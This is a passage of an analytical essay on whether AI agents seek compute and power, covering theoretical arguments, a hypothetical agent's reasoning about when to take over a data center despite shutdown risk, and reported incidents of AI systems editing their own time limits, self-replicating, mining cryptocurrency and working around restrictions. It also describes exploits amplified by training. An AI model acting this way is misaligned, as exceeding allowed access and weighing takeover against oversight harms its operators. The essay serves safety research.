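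Thorstad also questions what Turner and colleagues' method of counting objectives can predict. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, which the agent can never leave. The theorem then implies that most objectives favor going there, which would give designers an easy way to make an agent retire. If a clever agent instead realizes that all these states are much the same as shutdown, then the number of states is a poor guide to whether it will avoid shutdown. Training also does not choose objectives at random, so an outcome that most objectives favor may still be unlikely, just as an ordinary person is unlikely to commit a crime against an old lady crossing the road, even though most of the things one could do to her are crimes.

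In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to earlier versions of these objections and defends part of the original claim. Tarsney proved that if one choice lets an agent do everything another would, and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to take the first. If the extra abilities would help the agent whatever its goal, it is almost certain to take that choice and would accept at least a small sacrifice or risk to do so. Compute might be such an all-purpose resource, though Tarsney warns that this idealizes it.

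Gallow and Tarsney reach different results largely because they give the agent different things to care about. Gallow's agent can have desires about every detail of what happens, including whether it acquires a computer, and it is as likely to dislike acquiring one as to like it. Tarsney's agent cares only about final outcomes. The cauldron agent is like Tarsney's because it is scored only on the cauldron. A language model that has learned from human writing and human feedback may well care about how it reaches a result.

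Tarsney's conclusion is limited because we can't rank many kinds of power without knowing what the agent wants. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One kind of power lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the others equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster should prefer the first kind, which lets it avoid the disaster for certain. An agent that wants only one outcome should prefer the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance of getting that outcome instead of 1/3.

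Tarsney expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents unless pursuing it has serious drawbacks or their prospects are already very good. The cauldron agent is already so likely to succeed that absolute power over the world could raise its chance of success by only 0.1 percentage points. The general arguments are therefore most worrying for agents with open-ended objectives and agents that expect to fail without more resources.

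### From wanting compute to taking it

An agent that would benefit from more compute has to use some of what it already has to work out how to get more. An agent with little compute may never work out how to break into a data center. The easiest methods are often legitimate, such as asking the user for a bigger budget. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that an agent like theirs would trade with people only as long as trade got it more than force would.

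The attempt may also fail. Suppose the cauldron agent could take over a data center, but there is a 1% chance that the operators would notice and switch the agent off before it filled the cauldron. The attempt would lower its chance of success by about one percentage point, and the extra compute could raise it by at most 0.1 percentage points. The agent should leave the data center alone however high the stakes are, because higher stakes increase the possible gain and the possible loss in the same proportion. It should accept at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining its plan.

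The agent that counts buckets should take far greater risks. If unlimited compute would raise its expected total from 4,000 buckets to about a million, it should attempt the takeover even with a 99% chance of ending up with none. Security measures that would easily deter the first agent might not deter this one.

Designers can also train a system to accept limits. Omohundro doubted that this would work on a powerful system, because one given an aversion to changing its own code might build another program to do the forbidden thinking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that seeking power often produces results that earn rewards, so punishing the cases that people notice could teach a system to seek power discreetly.

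Thorstad is more hopeful about language models, which understand human values much better than a simple program with one hard-coded goal. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, now an old model, whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. But an answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what a model will do during a long task. The Claude models in the incidents described earlier had also been trained to behave well, and some still worked around restrictions.

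A system could also use a great deal of compute without wanting any. The online story *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* describes a fictional text-predicting model that has no goals and no memory between questions. A user asks it for a better way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. The model suggests a short program that prompts the model for ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs all the code. The user doesn't run the program, but if somebody did, copies of it might spread to every computer they could reach. Training a model not to seek resources might not remove this risk, because the demand for compute comes from the plan the model suggests.

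### Systems that have changed their own limits

The best-known real case, from August 2024, involves the AI Scientist, a system built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI. It used language models to propose machine-learning experiments, write and run the code, and write up the results. The company limited how long each experiment could run. When some experiments took too long, the system tried to change the code that set the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, it wrote a program that kept starting new copies of itself until somebody stopped it.

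Neither event is good evidence that the system wanted compute. It was supposed to get its code to work, and programmers often respond to a timeout error by raising the limit. The program that kept restarting was probably a mistake, since the extra copies used computing power without improving the experiment. Both events still show that a system can exceed its limits by accident or habit if its designers let it edit the code that enforces them.

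At the end of 2025, a team at Alibaba reported that an AI agent in training had used the team's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had asked it to. This unauthorized use of compute is harder to explain as debugging, but it doesn't match the prediction that an agent will seek compute to think better, because mining leaves less compute for the agent's task.

Claude Mythos Preview acted more clearly on purpose when it ran commands on a university's server, as described in the previous section, but there is no sign that it did so to gain processing power for improving its own decisions.

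Researchers could use the theory to test whether an agent seeks more compute deliberately or out of habit. They could give the agent a time limit it can change, and include some tasks where extra time would help a lot and others where it would not help at all. They could also vary the value of a good answer and the penalty for breaking the limit. An agent that weighs the value of computation should extend its time mainly when extra time is useful, more often when a good answer is worth more, and less often when the penalty is larger. An agent that extends the limit equally often in every condition is probably just trying to clear an error message.

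## Whether the limits on search recede as compute grows

The scaling result proved earlier shows that a rational agent's search depends only on S/c, the stakes divided by the cost of a computation. Dividing c by ten therefore has the same effect on the search as multiplying S by ten. If c is low enough, the agent can search widely even when the task is trivial.

Suppose a full cauldron is worth $1 to the agent and a search sure to uncover the flood costs one cent. The flood raises the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%, which is worth only 0.09 cents, so the agent should carry its four buckets without searching. If computing gets ten times cheaper every year, the search will cost 0.1 cents after one year and 0.01 cents after two. By then the agent should search, even though a full cauldron is still worth $1.

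Cheaper computing doesn't lower the agent's other costs. If the self-replicating water carriers cost ten cents more to build than the buckets, a gain of 0.09 cents won't cover the difference, even if computing is free. Higher stakes could make the carriers worth building. A cheaper processor shortens a delay only if it is faster or the agent can use several at once.

### The price of a given level of performance

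*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measures how quickly the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls, counting both how much text each model writes and the price of that text. Between April 2024 and November 2025, this price fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year among the models that offered the best value. Better algorithms accounted for a factor of about 3, and the rest came from cheaper hardware and stronger competition. On a set of difficult science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest group of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

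*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a similar rough estimate that the price of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, the model o4-mini wrote about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to match that score. Each token cost more, so the total price fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

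Token prices have fallen more slowly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found a 600-fold drop between 2020 and 2026, a little under threefold a year. Token prices matter less here than the price of a given result, because an agent that can get the same answer from a smaller model has no reason to use the larger one.

If the price of computing falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, modest limits on search don't last long. In the first section's example of a million plans, the search that ended in a flood was about 91 times as long as the one that usually ended in four buckets. In two to three years, the longer search would cost what the shorter one costs now.

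People have used much of the saving to make models think more. The price of a given benchmark score fell, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI as saying that its o1 model thought for seconds, its Deep Research tool for minutes, and an experimental model in 2025 for hours. The theory predicts longer thinking when computing gets cheaper, but developers also compete for the highest benchmark scores and may spend more than an ordinary user would find worthwhile.

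### Chips and electricity

The world's computing capacity is growing quickly, though demand seems to be growing faster. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Capacity for running AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in November 2026, while raw computing power rose 2.6-fold. Agent capacity grew faster because it also depends on memory and on the connections between chips.

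Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025, the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips, about 40% of the total supply, could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second with a leading open model, depending on how much text the model had to read first. Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, while rough indicators suggest that demand is growing about tenfold. If that continues, it expects the best models to become more expensive and ordinary users to switch to smaller ones.

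Electricity is another constraint. OpenAI's computers drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, according to Epoch AI. The later amount could power about 1.5 million average American homes. AI chips were also scarce in November 2026, with demand still exceeding supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

These constraints limit how many wide searches can run at once much more than they limit any single search. Even at the lowest estimate, the Blackwell chips could produce the 5 million tokens that GPT-5.2 used on FrontierMath in about a hundredth of a second. A worse shortage would raise c for everyone, and only the agents whose owners expected to gain the most would keep searching widely. The stakes would then affect how widely agents search more than they do when compute is plentiful.

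### Why more compute may add little depth

How much further an agent can search with more compute depends on how the plans are structured. In the example of a million plans, the agent examines them in random order, so ten times the compute lets it examine ten times as many. But many plans are sequences of steps, and each added step multiplies the number of possible sequences.

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. Looking one move ahead means examining 35 possibilities, looking two ahead means 35 × 35, or 1,225, and looking d ahead means 35^d. A program that examines every possibility therefore needs 35 times the compute to look one move further. If its compute is multiplied by k, it gains

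ln(k) / ln(35)

moves, which is about a fifth of a move for twice the compute. Of course, no program can look a fifth of a move ahead, but five successive doublings would add almost one move.

With this kind of search, an agent's lookahead grows slowly as compute gets cheaper. If the price of compute falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, the agent can look one step further ahead every 1.5 to 2.2 years. If planning the flood takes four more steps than the agent can now look ahead, finding that plan will take about 1.5 million times the compute, and the price will take six to nine years to fall that far.

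### How learned judgment shortens the search

Good chess players notice a few promising moves among the 35 available and think only about those. AI systems can learn to do the same, and extra compute then lets them look much further ahead. The table shows how many more steps ahead an agent can look if it considers all 35 choices at each step, or only the best three.

| Compute multiplied by | Extra steps with 35 choices | Extra steps with 3 choices |
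|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.9 | 12.6 |

Good judgment about which choices to consider also lets an agent look further ahead with the same compute. If it narrows 35 choices at each step to three, the number of ten-step plans falls from about 2.8 quadrillion to 59,049. An agent with enough compute to examine 59,049 plans can then look ten steps ahead, compared with only three if it has to try every choice.

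Judgment also determines which distant plans an agent can reach. An agent that has learned from ordinary human plans will probably discard a plan for self-replicating water carriers at the first step, and searching the remaining branches more deeply won't recover it. An agent that has learned from scores may keep the plan because similar ones have scored well. Cheaper compute can also let an agent discard fewer options. Considering four choices instead of three at each of ten steps takes about 18 times the compute, an increase that between one and two years of falling prices would offset.

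### Distant solutions in mathematics

Recent results in mathematics show how far this kind of search can reach. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and that the papers fall into 372 families of results, which include full solutions and partial progress. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Many of the proofs come with a version that a computer can check.

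The model can't have found these proofs by trying every possible sequence of steps. A proof of only 100 steps, with 35 choices at each, would be one of about 10^154 sequences. Each result took an average of about three hours of the thinking compute that OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro service uses. If that average leaves out the unsuccessful attempts, and they took equally long, the total is about 32 hours for each family of results, which is still far too little for an exhaustive search.

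Such results are also cheap. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the token cost of solving ten open problems at roughly $2,000, or about $200 each. By comparison, Gundlach and colleagues note that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task in 2024 to run its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles.

One earlier result resembles an extreme solution in form. The problem is to arrange dots on a flat page so that as many pairs as possible are exactly the same distance apart. Mathematicians had expected something like a square grid to be about the best arrangement. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes how a model built a grid with special symmetries in a higher-dimensional space and mapped it onto the page. The resulting arrangement has more pairs at the same distance than the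 square grid does, and it is too complicated to draw, even for a small number of dots.

This solution did no harm, because the number of pairs was exactly what the mathematicians wanted to increase. But it shows that a model can find a high-scoring option far from what people had in mind without searching exhaustively. The example is also unrepresentative, since ordinary solutions to minor problems don't get news coverage. Most of the 4,000 problems in the October release led to no published result, so there are still many problems that a leading model can't solve with a few hours of search.

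### Returns to longer reasoning

Mathematics suits long searches because a model can often tell whether a step is valid. The benefit of longer reasoning in general is harder to estimate, but each further increase usually helps less. Epoch AI discusses a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. The chart shows that 100 times as much reasoning raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to about 80%, or roughly nine percentage points per doubling. Someone who needs the last few points may therefore need many times as much reasoning as someone content with a good score.

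Longer reasoning explains only part of the recent progress in AI. Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on a science benchmark improved about half as fast when they held the cost of running it fixed. The slowdown was smaller in competition mathematics and software engineering. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before answering, according to Epoch AI.

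More reasoning can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which models became less accurate as they reasoned longer. Some were simple counting questions with irrelevant numbers added, and certain models paid more attention to those numbers the longer they reasoned. Two newer models, Qwen3.5-27B and GLM-5.2, had similar problems in the studies described earlier.

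A performance profile that eventually falls gives an agent a reason to stop, however little time or compute further thinking would take. But it doesn't reliably prevent extreme solutions, because a distracted model is likely to choose a bad plan, which may be harmful. Developers also try to remove these failures, since users want accurate answers. If they succeed, the profile will keep rising for longer and the agent will have reason to search further.

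The length of a model's reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what it can find. Epoch AI points out that developers can train models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. It also notes that how much models can work out in a single step, without writing anything down, appears to be growing exponentially. A token limit that kept a model from finding an exploit in 2025 may therefore not stop its successor from finding it.

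### Search carried out during training

A model can also use the results of a search through possible behaviors carried out during training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

Suppose a model has a one in a million chance of trying an exploit, and each time the exploit earns a high score, training doubles the odds that the model will try it again. The first success takes a million attempts on average, the second half a million, the third a quarter of a million, and so on. After 20 successes, the model uses the exploit more than half the time. This takes about two million attempts in total, half of them spent finding the exploit the first time.

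Limiting the untrained model to ten candidates per task would have protected its users well, because it would have come across the exploit only about once in 100,000 tasks. The same limit does almost nothing after training, because the exploit is usually the first candidate the model considers. This may help explain why additional training on reasoning tasks increased specification gaming more than a higher effort setting did in the experiments described earlier.

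Training can also justify a wide search that no single task would, because the gains add up across all the model's future tasks, even if each is trivial. An agent that thinks about a single cauldron pays for the whole search and gains only 0.09 cents from finding the flood. A company that trains an agent to fill a million cauldrons pays for the search once. If it judges the agent by the same flawed score, the flood is worth $900 in total, so a search costing hundreds of dollars is worthwhile.

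Epoch AI describes how developers train cheaper models on the reasoning of expensive ones. This process, called distillation, is a major reason the price of a given level of performance falls. If the reasoning includes exploits, the cheaper model may learn them without having to search for them itself.

However, an agent can learn only exploits that work in its training environment. If it trains in a simulated workshop where it can't build other machines, it won't learn to flood the room with self-replicating water carriers, though it may learn a general habit of looking for loopholes. Training also leaves records, so the designers can read some of the two million attempts, notice the exploit and correct the score before they release the model. This is easier if the exploit is common than if it has happened only once or twice.

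### Whether hard problems always outgrow machines

Some limits on search will remain however cheap computing becomes. In Russell and Subramanian's example, a chess program may take 10^50 times too long to find the right move. If the price of computing fell tenfold every year, closing that gap would take 50 years, and nobody has good reason to expect the trend to last that long. Epoch AI thinks it may slow sooner, because models probably can't keep shrinking without losing their general abilities. It also warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the recent fall in price, since cheap distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work.

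An agent doesn't need to find the best possible option to do something extreme. Chess programs surpassed the best human players long ago without working out the game to the end. Likewise, an agent told to fill a cauldron may never find the best way to do it, but it may still find a plan that causes a flood, and that plan only has to score higher than pouring in four buckets. The fact that no machine can solve some problems is reassuring only if finding extreme solutions is one of those problems.

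How fast the limits recede depends on the problem. If a program needs a machine only a fixed number of times faster, as in asymptotic bounded optimality, falling prices will make the equivalent computing power affordable fairly soon. A factor of 1,000 takes three to four years at the rates above. If the required factor grows with each extra step, progress depends mainly on better judgment about which steps to consider. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a benchmark that may help measure that kind of progress, with 68 open mathematical problems that AI systems must settle within a fixed budget. If later systems solve more of the problems on the same budget, the improvement will not have come from higher spending.

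People also give more capable systems harder problems, so the best systems are always working near their limits. The rising cost of running the best models fits this pattern. On the hardest problems, bounded agents may be as constrained as ever. But a task such as filling a cauldron doesn't get harder from one year to the next, so the limits on search can disappear for the ordinary tasks that people delegate with the least supervision.
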